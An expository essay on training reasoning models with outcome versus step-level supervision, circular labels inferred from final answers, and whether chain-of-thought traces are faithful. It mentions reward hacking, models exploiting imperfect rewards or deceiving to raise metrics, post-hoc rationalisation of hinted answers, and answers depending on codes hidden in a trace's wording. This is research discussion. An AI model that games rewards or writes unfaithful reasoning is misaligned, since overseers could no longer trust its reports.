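# Training reasoning on step labels inferred from the final answer

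## Supervising the answer and supervising the steps

Outcome supervision trains a model with feedback that depends only on whether its final answer is correct. Process supervision uses feedback on the intermediate steps that lead to the answer. Checking an answer often takes almost no effort, while checking steps takes an expert's time, so developers often infer the step labels from the correct answer. A model may not learn anything about the steps from labels made this way.

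### One problem, graded twice

School arithmetic shows the difference most simply. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems for grade-school pupils. One of them goes roughly like this: Beth bakes four batches of cookies in a week, two dozen to a batch, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person eat? A language model, which produces text one fragment (or token) at a time, might write:

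1. Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen cookies.
2. 8 dozen is 96 cookies.
3. 96 cookies among 16 people is 6 each.

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes between the question and the answer. This one is sound, meaning that every step is correct and follows from what came before.

Suppose the model writes "4 + 2 = 6, so each person eats 6 cookies." The working adds batches to dozens and ignores the 16 people, but the answer is still correct. Outcome supervision therefore gives this trace the same reward as the sound one, while process supervision would mark its only step wrong.

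Outcome supervision can also fail to reward correct steps. A trace that correctly reaches 96 cookies but then divides wrongly and answers 8 gets no reward, just as gibberish would. Process supervision would credit the first two steps and mark the third as wrong. The difficulty of working out which step deserves credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

### How the feedback reaches the model

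The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects questions x paired with texts y to imitate, then adjusts a pretrained language model's parameters to maximise the sum of log Pr(y | x), the log-probability that the model assigns to those texts. Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* that y can contain either the final answer alone or the full reasoning. If y is just "6", the model learns to produce answers, whereas if y is a full reasoning trace, the model learns to produce similar traces and is trained to imitate every line, good or bad.

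In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, the model writes its own reasoning traces and a program scores the final answers. The best-known public example is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which sampled 16 outputs for each question. For mathematics, a rule compared the number in the answer box with the known answer, and for programming, the developers ran the code against tests. The training algorithm then gave each output an "advantage", calculated as its reward minus the average reward of the 16 outputs, divided by the standard deviation of their rewards.

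If 4 of the 16 outputs for the cookie problem end in 6, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the four correct outputs then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the other twelve gets about −0.58. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which cancels out if all 16 outputs comply.) Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the four correct outputs. If one of them is "4 + 2 = 6", it gets the same +1.73 as the other three.

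DeepSeek deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that patterns set by people would limit what the model could discover. The accuracy of the model's final answers on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Developers can also train a second model to score solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct, which is useful when the correct answer isn't known. Cobbe and colleagues built an early one, which they called a verifier. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to output the probability that a solution was correct. On new problems, they sampled 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as making the original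 model 30 times bigger. They acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning would reach the right answer and be labelled correct. They also found that a verifier much smaller than the solution-writing model still worked well, and suspected that it often relied on fairly coarse heuristics rather than thorough checking.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, given the question and the steps before it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied the step scores to get one score for the whole solution. Xiao and Zhu suggest taking the lowest step score instead, reasoning that an argument is only as good as its weakest step. Step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a solution score of about 0.16 by the first rule and 0.2 by the second.

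The name "process reward model" is ambiguous. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use it for a model that estimates whether a step is correct, and others for a model that estimates how likely the partial solution is to end in the right answer. These two quantities can differ widely. For example, the line "4 + 2 = 6, so each person eats 6 cookies" is bad reasoning, but if the right answer is 6, a trace containing that line will almost certainly reach it.

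### Named attributes as steps

Image classification involves a similar choice. An ordinary classifier predicts the class directly from pixels, while a concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes of the image, which serve as the steps, and then predicts the class from them.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built two kinds. One graded knee x-rays for arthritis by way of ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other sorted bird photographs into 200 species by way of 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. In the version that trains both stages together, the quantity to minimise is

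(error on the class) + λ × (total error on the attributes)

where λ is a positive number that the developer picks. The first term is outcome supervision and the second is process supervision. As λ shrinks towards zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier that happens to have a narrow layer in the middle, and nothing ties that layer to bone spurs or beaks any more.

The model lost little accuracy by predicting attributes first. On the x-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck model did slightly better than the ordinary one, and on the birds it misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary model. In exchange, users can dispute individual attributes. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can correct that attribute and see the grade change.

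That works because the second stage of a bottleneck model receives only the attributes. A language model, however, still has the question in its input when it produces the answer, so the answer need not depend on the trace at all.

### Why anyone wants supervised steps

The first reason is accuracy, on which the evidence is mixed. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that the two kinds of supervision gave similar rates of wrong final answers on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, and found that step labels produced the better reward model. That result and the verifier result above both concern picking the best of many finished solutions. Step scores have worked less well as rewards in reinforcement learning. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*,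 report that these rewards have brought only limited improvement over outcome rewards, and attribute this to scores that measure whether a step could lead to the right answer instead of whether the step is right.

*DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored answers or steps, because large-scale training tends to lead to reward hacking, where outputs score well without being good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that process rewards are easier to hack when developers specify them badly. So the accuracy argument alone would not persuade everyone to pay for step labels, at least where a program can check the answers.

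The second reason is that people read the steps. A pupil who asks a tutoring program about Beth's cookies wants to learn how to do the sum, and "4 + 2 = 6" would do harm even though the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can easily filter out bad working when it leads to a wrong answer, but bad working is much harder to catch when the answer is right, and this is what the pupil will end up seeing.

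The third reason is oversight, and it is probably the most far-reaching. Some results are hard to judge on their own. The last line of a proof only repeats the statement that the question asked for, so a grader has to check the argument. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians do this for proofs and solutions that three leading models of 2025 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct from beginning to end.

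Besides mistakes, researchers worry about a model's motives. Lightman and colleagues argue that an outcome reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that in the worst case a model could become misaligned after learning to exploit the difference. Uesato and colleagues hope that steps people can follow will help expose systems that get good-looking results by deception, such as subtly manipulating people to raise a metric. This depends on the steps being the ones that actually produced the result.

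### What a step label costs

Labeling steps by hand requires someone to read every line, and for hard material that person has to be capable of writing the solution themselves. The annotators for *Hard2Verify*, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours on 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, including three rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes per step, or two and a half hours per solution.

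Traces of AI agents at work, which include actions such as web searches and code edits, are no quicker to label. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that each trace in TRAIL, a collection of agent traces with errors marked by hand, cost about $38 to label. One person spent 35 minutes on each trace and four others spent 20 minutes each checking it, for a total of 115 minutes at $20 an hour.

Traces have also become long. *TRACES* (2026) counted steps in the output of three open reasoning models and found averages of 14 to 40 on GSM8K and 95 to 117 on a set of harder competition problems. The one model it measured on AIME problems averaged 469. These steps are short, around 30 or 40 tokens each, so the 16-minute figure does not apply to them, but a grader still has to read them all. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write that as problems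 approach the limit of expert ability, graders may need a model's help to find the errors.

The deeper problem is that step labels for one trace can't be reused for another. Once an answer key is written, a program can use it to grade any number of attempts. But a hard problem has too many valid solutions for anyone to list the correct steps in advance, as Xiao and Zhu note, so each new attempt has to be read and labeled separately.

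*DeepSeek-R1* reports that its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 rounds on 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million traces. At a generous ten minutes each, reading them would take nearly 900,000 hours. By comparison, PRM800K, the large set of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, covers 75,000 solutions.

Developers have therefore looked for substitutes, and four of them start from the one thing that is cheap to know, the correct answer:

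- With images, a developer can copy the attributes from the class, as Koh and colleagues did when they marked every crow as black-winged if more than half of the crows in the data had that label.
- A developer can sample many traces and keep for fine-tuning only those that end in the correct answer, a rule known as an outcome filter.
- A developer can show a model the correct answer and ask it to write reasoning that gets there, which produces an answer-conditioned trace.
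- A developer can cut a trace off after a given step, sample several continuations, and score the step by the share of them that end correctly, which gives a rollout label.

All four produce outcome-derived labels, meaning that the label on a step, trace or concept is inferred wholly or partly from the correct final answer. These labels have the same format as an expert's and are used the same way in training, but no one has read the step and judged it. What does training on them teach a model about the steps?

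## When a label on a step only restates the answer

What a model can learn from a step label depends on what the labeller used to make it. A label is circular to the extent that the labeller relied on the correct answer instead of the step. In the extreme case, the labeller never looked at the step, and anyone who knew the answer could have written the same label.

### Circularity in symbols

Let X be a photograph of a bird, Y its species, and C a label for one attribute, such as black wings. If the labeller copied the attribute from the species, then C = f(Y), where f is a fixed rule. The conditional entropy H(C|Y) measures how uncertain someone who knows Y still is about C. Here it is zero, because the rule leaves nothing open. The conditional mutual information measures what the label and the photograph share beyond what the species already settles:

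I(C; X | Y) = H(C | Y) − H(C | X, Y)

Entropy is never negative, and seeing the photograph can't increase the average uncertainty about C, so both terms on the right are zero and I(C; X | Y) = 0. Someone who already knows that the bird is a crow learns nothing more about this photograph from the label.

Suppose a dataset has three photographs of crows. Two show a black wing clearly, and in the third a branch hides both wings. Copying the "black wing" label from the species gives 1, 1, 1. A labeller who marks only what is visible in each photograph gives 1, 1, 0. Given "crow", the copied labels have zero entropy, while the labeller's have −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3), or about 0.92 bits. Since the photograph determines the labeller's label, all 0.92 bits are information about the photograph.

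Training on 1, 1, 1 pushes a model to report black wings where no wing is visible, which it can only do by recognising the crow from something else. On the standard bird dataset, the copied labels match the labels people gave to individual photographs only about 82% of the time. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could score 100% on the copied labels by identifying the species and looking up its attributes in a table. The knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used don't have this problem. Radiologists recorded findings for each x-ray, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different findings, and H(C|Y) is above zero.

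Researchers have sometimes assumed I(C; X | Y) = 0 on purpose. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2010 system by Branson and colleagues that assumed attributes were independent of the image given the class, to make the probabilities easy to compute. With copied labels, this assumption is exactly true of the training data.

The same test works for reasoning traces. X is now a step together with the question and the earlier steps, and Y is replaced by R, which is 1 if the trace ended in the correct answer and 0 if it didn't. When Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM, they used R as the label for every step of a solution. In the cookie problem, the correct line "8 dozen is 96 cookies" therefore gets a 0 if a later step goes wrong, while "4 + 2 = 6" gets a 1. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) states more generally that under outcome supervision,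 the learner observes every step but gets evidence about whether a step was valid only through R.

### What else the labeller saw

Most outcome-derived labels fall somewhere short of the extreme case. The table starts with the labeller who saw least.

| Source of the label | What the labeller saw | What enters besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Class copy | The class | General knowledge about the class |
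| Outcome filter | The last line of the trace and the answer key | Whether this trace reached the answer |
| Answer-conditioned trace | The question and the correct answer | The writer's own knowledge of how to solve such problems |
| Rollout label | The steps so far and how their continuations ended | How often one particular model succeeds from this point |
| Annotator with a reference solution | The question, the trace and a correct solution | A person's reading of each step |
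| Blind annotator | The question and the steps up to this one | A reading of the step, with no answer to lean on |
| Mechanical check | The step and the statements it relies on | The rules of logic or arithmetic |

More information doesn't always produce a better label. An outcome filter only compares two answers, but the model that wrote the trace was answer-blind, meaning that it saw only the question. Reaching the right answer is therefore some evidence that its reasoning was good. A model that is given the answer can reach it even with bad reasoning, so reaching it is no evidence of good reasoning, and the quality of the steps depends entirely on the model's competence.

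An outcome filter also provides little information. R can carry at most one bit per trace, however many steps the trace has. In the earlier cookie example, where 4 of 16 attempts succeed, it carries about 0.81 bits.

Rollout labels distinguish between the steps of a trace, but Yang and colleagues describe the rollout estimate as still "anchored to the final target". In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) group it with methods that infer a step's correctness from the outcome, rather than those in which a person or model judges the step directly.

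Even human step labels often depend partly on the answer. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solution along with the model's solution and asked them to find the first major mistake, defined as a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second half of that definition is about the outcome. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one method, but gave them the final answers, which could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. The answer also affected which solutions the labellers saw, because the researchers mostly picked convincing solutions with wrong answers. Only about 14% of the solutions in their dataset, PRM800K, reach the correct answer.

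Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how much seeing the correct answer affects language models that grade step-by-step solutions. Eight models looked for errors in 237 solutions to hard physics questions, with and without the answer. Having the answer raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of clean ones they passed) from 0.637 to 0.796. But the gain in catching errors came from solutions with wrong final answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer and an error in the reasoning, that share changed by an estimated −8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3.

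The researchers then gave seven of the graders false information about the answer without changing the solutions. When they told graders that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct, the share flagged fell by 66 points, to well below the rate for graders who saw no answer. When they gave graders a wrong answer as the correct one for a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of these new cases the graders blamed a good step in the middle of the reasoning because the solution's final answer didn't match. People may defer to an answer key less than these models did, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a label is independent of the answer just because someone read every step.

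The obvious remedy is to hide the answer from the labeller. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had models judge each step from only the question and the preceding steps, to avoid hindsight bias. On grade-school problems, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched human labels of step correctness 90% of the time with this method, up from 63% when it judged whole traces. The stronger GPT-4o improved only from 90% to 93%. *ScalePRM* (2025) also uses no answer key and combines a model's many attempts to verify the same solution. However, labellers who misread the question can't correct the mistake by checking the answer, which is why Lightman and colleagues said they showed it.

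Where possible, a mechanical check avoids both problems. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step of a logic problem into a separate inference and uses Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to test whether each inference is valid. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but notes that most step labels still come from human annotators or sampled continuations.

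### The case against outcome-derived labels

The central argument against these labels has four parts:

1. The labeller computes the step's label from the answer.
2. The label therefore carries no information about the step beyond the answer.
3. Wrong steps can lead to right answers.
4. The label therefore doesn't favour right steps over wrong steps that work.

One objection to the first part is that the rule that turns answers into labels contains knowledge that the answers lack. A model can't learn from the word "crow" alone that crows have black wings. Someone had to look at crows, and Koh and colleagues derived their rule from a majority vote over labels for individual photographs. The rule also links classes together. If crows and cormorants both get the label "black wings" and gulls don't, the model has to find something that separates the two groups, and wing colour is a good candidate.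 In symbols, I(C; X) can be well above zero while I(C; X | Y) is zero. This objection seems right, but a model that is already good at telling species apart can memorise a 200-row table without ever detecting wings.

Step labels inferred from the final answer can do more than restate it. Rollout labels score a step by whether continuations from it reach the correct answer. Two traces with the same final answer can get different scores for their third steps, so the labels must contain some information about the steps. Zhang and colleagues argue that the labels measure the chance of future success, which is the wrong quantity for judging a step. The model that writes the continuations may recover from a wrong step, or fail after a right one because the rest of the problem is too hard for it.

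A result from Uesato and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the argument. On the same solutions, their ORM's step scores matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time, even though the ORM had been trained only on final-answer labels.

Each of those training labels restated an outcome, but the ORM learned from 96 sampled solutions per problem across thousands of problems. Adding batches to dozens gives the right number of cookies for Beth but the wrong number in most other problems, so a model that sees enough outcomes can learn that this is a bad step. The dataset can therefore carry information beyond the answers even if no single label does. The researchers suspected that the ORM found it easier to learn to recognise correct steps than to work out the answer internally. They also warned against generalising, because wrong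 steps seldom produce right answers in mathematics.

Models sometimes reach a correct answer through a wrong step. One of Uesato and colleagues' problems asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the correct answer of 12.

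The main dispute is over how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning, and estimates vary widely. Yeadon and colleagues found an error in 24 of the 154 physics solutions with correct answers that they examined, or about 16%. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the correct answers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The paper counts a trace as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on the paper's own scale of reasoning quality, so the figure depends on that threshold.

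*Reasoning Jury* (2026) supports the objection that wrong steps rarely lead to correct answers. A panel of models looked for defects in one model's solutions to AIME 2026 competition problems. Traces with correct answers averaged 0.17 fatal defects, compared with 2.31 for traces with wrong answers. Keeping only the correct answers would therefore remove most of the fatally bad reasoning. But when Zhang and colleagues checked correct-answer solutions by hand, they found that flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems, where step labels also cost most.

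The conclusion depends on the words "that work". Among traces that succeed, an outcome filter gives every step the same label, so it can't rank the sound trace above "4 + 2 = 6". Over all attempts, though, it favours right steps whenever they succeed more often than wrong ones. It fails when the model finds a shortcut, a wrong procedure that gives right answers on the training data. A shortcut that always works would even score higher under the filter than a correct method that the model sometimes gets wrong. The argument therefore rules out copied class labels as evidence about a single image. Its force against the other kinds of label depends on how often wrong steps succeed.

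### Four problems that look similar

Circularity is easy to confuse with noise. The original bird labels came from one online worker per photograph, and workers made mistakes. More workers per photograph would have reduced the errors. Koh and colleagues instead took a majority vote across all the photographs of a species, which removed much of the noise but also removed the differences between photographs, and so made the labels circular. A circular label can be perfectly accurate about crows in general, but even a noisy label can carry information about the particular photograph that a circular one lacks. A labeller who tosses a coin also produces I(C; X | Y) = 0, as circular labels do, but H(C|Y) is then one bit instead of zero.

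In the literature on concept bottleneck models, target leakage concerns the model's outputs, not its training labels. Such a model usually passes probabilities to a second stage. If it gives black wings a score of 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens, the second stage can learn to identify the species from that difference. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as the information the probabilities carry about the class beyond what the yes-or-no attributes carry. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes this kind of leakage but not circularity, because, as Saralajew and colleagues note, a full list of yes-or-no attributes copied from the species can still identify the species.

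Circularity is present in the labels before training starts, whereas reward hacking arises during training. Circular labels can make hacking easier because they don't penalize a bad step that leads to a correct answer. But a model could also hack a reward that is unrelated to the answer, for example by writing in a style that a process reward model (PRM) scores highly.

Ordinary credit assignment is the problem most closely related to circularity. Emadi models reasoning as a chain in which the outcome is correct only if every step is correct. A correct outcome therefore shows that every step was correct, and the only uncertainty is which steps were wrong in a failed trace. More data helps, although Emadi proves that the number of traces needed to judge a step grows exponentially with its distance from the end. In a manufacturing example where each stage preserves at most 85% of the signal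 from the one before, 10,000 test results are enough to judge stages up to about 47 places from the end. Circularity affects successful traces instead, because if a wrong step always leads to the right answer, no number of traces will show that it is wrong.

### A hard case: the X-ray with no findings

In some datasets, the answer depends on the steps, the reverse of all the examples so far. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays with 14 labels, which a rule-based program extracted from the summary section of radiologists' reports. Twelve of the labels are pathologies, such as pneumonia or a fracture. The other two are "Support Devices", for equipment such as pacemakers, and "No Finding". The program marks "No Finding" as positive if it has marked none of the 12 pathologies as positive or uncertain.

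Chauhan and colleagues used this dataset for a concept bottleneck model, in which 13 attributes predict whether an X-ray is normal. The attributes determine the class by definition (C → Y), but the test for circularity is whether the class also determines the attributes. Knowing that an X-ray is abnormal leaves open which pathologies it shows. With yes-or-no labels there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible combinations, and about 91% of the studies in the training set lack the "No Finding" label. For these studies, the attribute labels add plenty of information beyond the answer.

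Similar arrangements are common in medicine. *PadChest* (2019), another collection of chest X-rays, labels a report "Normal" only if the report has no label for a finding or diagnosis. The radiologists who graded the knee X-rays used the individual findings when deciding the grade.

The reversed direction creates a different weakness, because the model's second stage only has to relearn the rule that the program applied. Correcting the pathologies by hand must then eventually give the right class, even if the model never learned to detect a fracture. A rise in accuracy after such corrections is therefore weak evidence about the first stage.

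For the other 9% of studies, the formula gives the same result as it did for the copied crow wings, even though a radiologist examined each X-ray. "No Finding" fixes all 12 pathologies as absent, so their entropy given the answer is zero. If the list had only one pathology, this would be true of the whole dataset, because the pathology label would always be the opposite of the "No Finding" label, and no calculation on the labels could reveal which came first. The formula can show that a label adds nothing to the answer, but finding out whether the labeller looked requires knowing the label's history.

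Some of these labels may still be circular. The program treats a pathology that the report doesn't mention as neither positive nor uncertain, so a radiologist who glances at an X-ray, judges it normal and writes a one-line summary produces the same 12 absences as one who checked for each pathology in turn. The first radiologist decided on the overall verdict before the attributes, so those 12 labels only restate it.

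## What counts as genuine reasoning and what as rationalisation

A radiologist who decides at a glance that an image is normal may still be right that 12 specific pathologies are absent. A language model can also have an answer before it writes its reasoning trace. People who ask whether a trace is "genuine" reasoning may want to know whether it is sound, whether the model's answer depends on it, or whether the model worked forward from the question instead of backward from an answer it already had. Each of these can be true when the other two are false.

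### Four ways to reach 3,828

The whole numbers from 1 to 87 add up to 3,828. The usual method is to pair 1 with 87, 2 with 86 and so on, which gives 43 pairs of 88 with 44 left over in the middle. Imagine four models that all get the right answer:

- One model would answer 3,828 without any working. When a user asks for the working, it writes out the pairs without a mistake. The trace is sound, but the answer doesn't depend on it, and the model had the answer before it began.
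- Another model can't do the sum without working. It writes that there are 44 pairs of 87, which is wrong on both counts, and multiplies them to get 3,828 because the mistakes happen to cancel. The trace is unsound, but the model worked forward and got its answer from the trace. If someone changed the 44 to 45, the answer would change too.
- A developer shows a third model the answer and asks for an explanation. The model looks for numbers that multiply to 3,828, finds 44 and 87, and writes that there are 44 pairs of 87. A weaker model then reads this trace and takes its answer from it. That answer depends on the trace, although the trace is unsound and its writer worked backwards.
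- The last model pairs the numbers, forgets the 44 in the middle and gets 3,784. It then answers 3,828, which it would have done anyway. It worked forward, but the trace is unsound and the answer doesn't depend on it.

An outcome filter would keep all four traces, while a grader who marked every step would keep only the recital. Nobody could tell by reading which of the two "44 pairs of 87" traces came from an honest slip, because the text is the same. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes a similar point that flawless traces can come from step-by-step reasoning or from explanation after the fact. To find out which, a researcher has to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

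Real models do similar things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe "silent error correction", in which a model might calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13, then use 13 a few lines later without comment. They also describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, and an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had picked an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to the hinted answer.

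Hiding the answer doesn't guarantee that a model reasons from the question to the answer, because it may be able to answer without reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) studied five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On most kinds, they could predict a model's final answer quite reliably from its internal activations just before the trace began. Their predictions were weakest for logical deduction, where writing a trace also improved accuracy most. So a trace written without seeing the answer can still be a rationalisation, and this is more likely when the question is easy for the model.

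### Post-hoc, faithful and correct

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning post-hoc if a model generates it after the conclusion has been established. They point out that writing the trace before the answer doesn't show that the trace caused the answer. In their tests, models' answers depended heavily on the trace for some tasks and very little for others.

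An earlier write-up of Cox's work, *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, adds the condition that the answer the model had in advance must also influence its final answer. Its example is an excellent maths student who knows the answer to an exam problem on sight but derives it anyway, and would hand in a different answer if the derivation gave one. This refinement seems useful because an early guess is harmless if the reasoning can still change the answer.

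*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend.

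Whether reasoning is genuine is a separate question from whether it is correct. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Internally, it had combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. The school method is correct, but it isn't how the model got its answer. The explanation "44 pairs of 87" is wrong, but it is faithful if the model did multiply those numbers to get its answer.

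Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use human labels of the right answer, since a good explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Barez and colleagues likewise don't strictly require a faithful explanation to be sound, because the model's own reasoning may be unsound. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between unfaithfulness and wrong answers across models and datasets.

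This limits what even well-made step labels can do. An expert who marks each step as right or wrong is labelling soundness. A process reward model trained on those labels would rightly give the recited sum full marks, because nothing in it is wrong. Better labels of this kind would catch "44 pairs of 87" but wouldn't show whether the model needed its trace to reach the answer.

Post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning also differ. Lanham and colleagues state that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. But they expect post-hoc reasoning to have more ways of being unfaithful, because the answer does not depend on its accuracy.

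A trace can also omit parts of a model's computation without misrepresenting the parts it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to tests that classify a trace as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. A model's computation is spread across many parallel operations, so a few sentences cannot describe all of it. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that every explanation is an approximation, so researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead of looking for a single counterexample.

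### Should a trace explain anything?

Some writers think that the standard applied to traces in much of this debate is wrong. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) objects to treating a trace as faithful only if the final answer depends on the trace alone. A trace could accurately record reasoning that also produced the answer directly, so changing the trace would not change the answer. An answer could also depend on a trace through a code hidden in its wording, while the visible argument had no effect on the answer.

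He also doubts that this property is desirable, and offers a thought experiment. An experimenter asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then uses a machine to take over your voice. You hear yourself say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the language most commonly spoken in Paris is, but the machine switches off before the last word and lets you choose it. "French" is the honest answer, but it makes you unfaithful by the experimenter's standard. Researchers who plant a mistake in a model's trace put the model in much the same position. Cox and colleagues agree that giving the correct answer is perhaps the preferred behaviour here, though they still call it unfaithful.

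This argument is convincing for questions a model can answer without writing out its reasoning. It may also explain why Lanham and colleagues found larger models less faithful on most tasks, since more questions are easy for a larger model. But it doesn't apply to problems the model can't solve without its trace, and nostalgebraist doesn't claim it does. A model can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write a token, so longer calculations have to pass through the text. He concludes that people should read traces, with some caution.

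Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, go much further. They argue that a trace helps the model and needn't mean anything to a reader. They suggest thinking of it as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, the model produces some extra text PA such that

Pr(the model solves T, given T + PA) > Pr(the model solves T, given T)

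This inequality can hold even if PA is false, irrelevant or not in a human language. They add that readable traces can do harm, citing an experiment in which people who couldn't check the answers became more likely to accept wrong ones after seeing the model's trace. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) describes fine-tuning models on several styles of trace and asking 100 people to rate the traces. The long traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate models, but people found them the hardest to interpret.

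### Training on the wrong maze

The most striking evidence for this view comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained language models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Each trace listed every square the algorithm considered, along with its estimated costs, so a program could replay any trace a model wrote and check whether it was valid.

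The researchers then made a second training set by swapping the traces between mazes. The mazes and paths stayed correct, but each trace now described a search through some unrelated maze. Both sets contained 500,000 examples, and a third set had no traces at all. On 1,000 new mazes from the same generator, the models did as follows:

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
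|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | no traces |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |

Swapping in irrelevant traces helped slightly more than using correct ones. The gap was much larger with a different maze generator, where accuracy was 89.1% with swapped traces and 56.2% with correct ones. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised the first swapped-trace model's accuracy to 99.5%, though still none of its correct answers had a valid trace. But in a smaller experiment that swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. The researchers inferred that a consistent format matters more than correctness.

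This doesn't seem to hold generally. If it did, there would be little reason to pay for step labels to improve accuracy. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), who include two of the maze researchers, repeated the swap on artificial school maths problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. These problems come with a record of which quantities each step should use, so a program can check the traces. Models trained on swapped traces got 81.7% of problems right, compared with 87.6% for models trained with no traces and essentially all for models trained on correct traces.

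The swapped models' average also made them look better than they were, because it came mostly from short problems. On the longest problems in the training range, which took 15 operations, they scored 19.9%, compared with 98.8% for models trained on correct traces. Always answering zero would have scored about 15%. On problems of 20 operations, longer than any in training, the scores were 16.5% and 83.3%. So a meaningless trace was worse than no trace here, and it hurt accuracy most on problems that needed many steps.

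Other results also suggest that the content of traces matters. When Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with rows of dots, the model was no more accurate than it was with no trace. This is evidence against the idea that traces help merely by giving the model more time to compute. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that models trained on another model's traces were little affected by wrong numbers in the steps but did badly when researchers deleted, inserted or shuffled whole steps.

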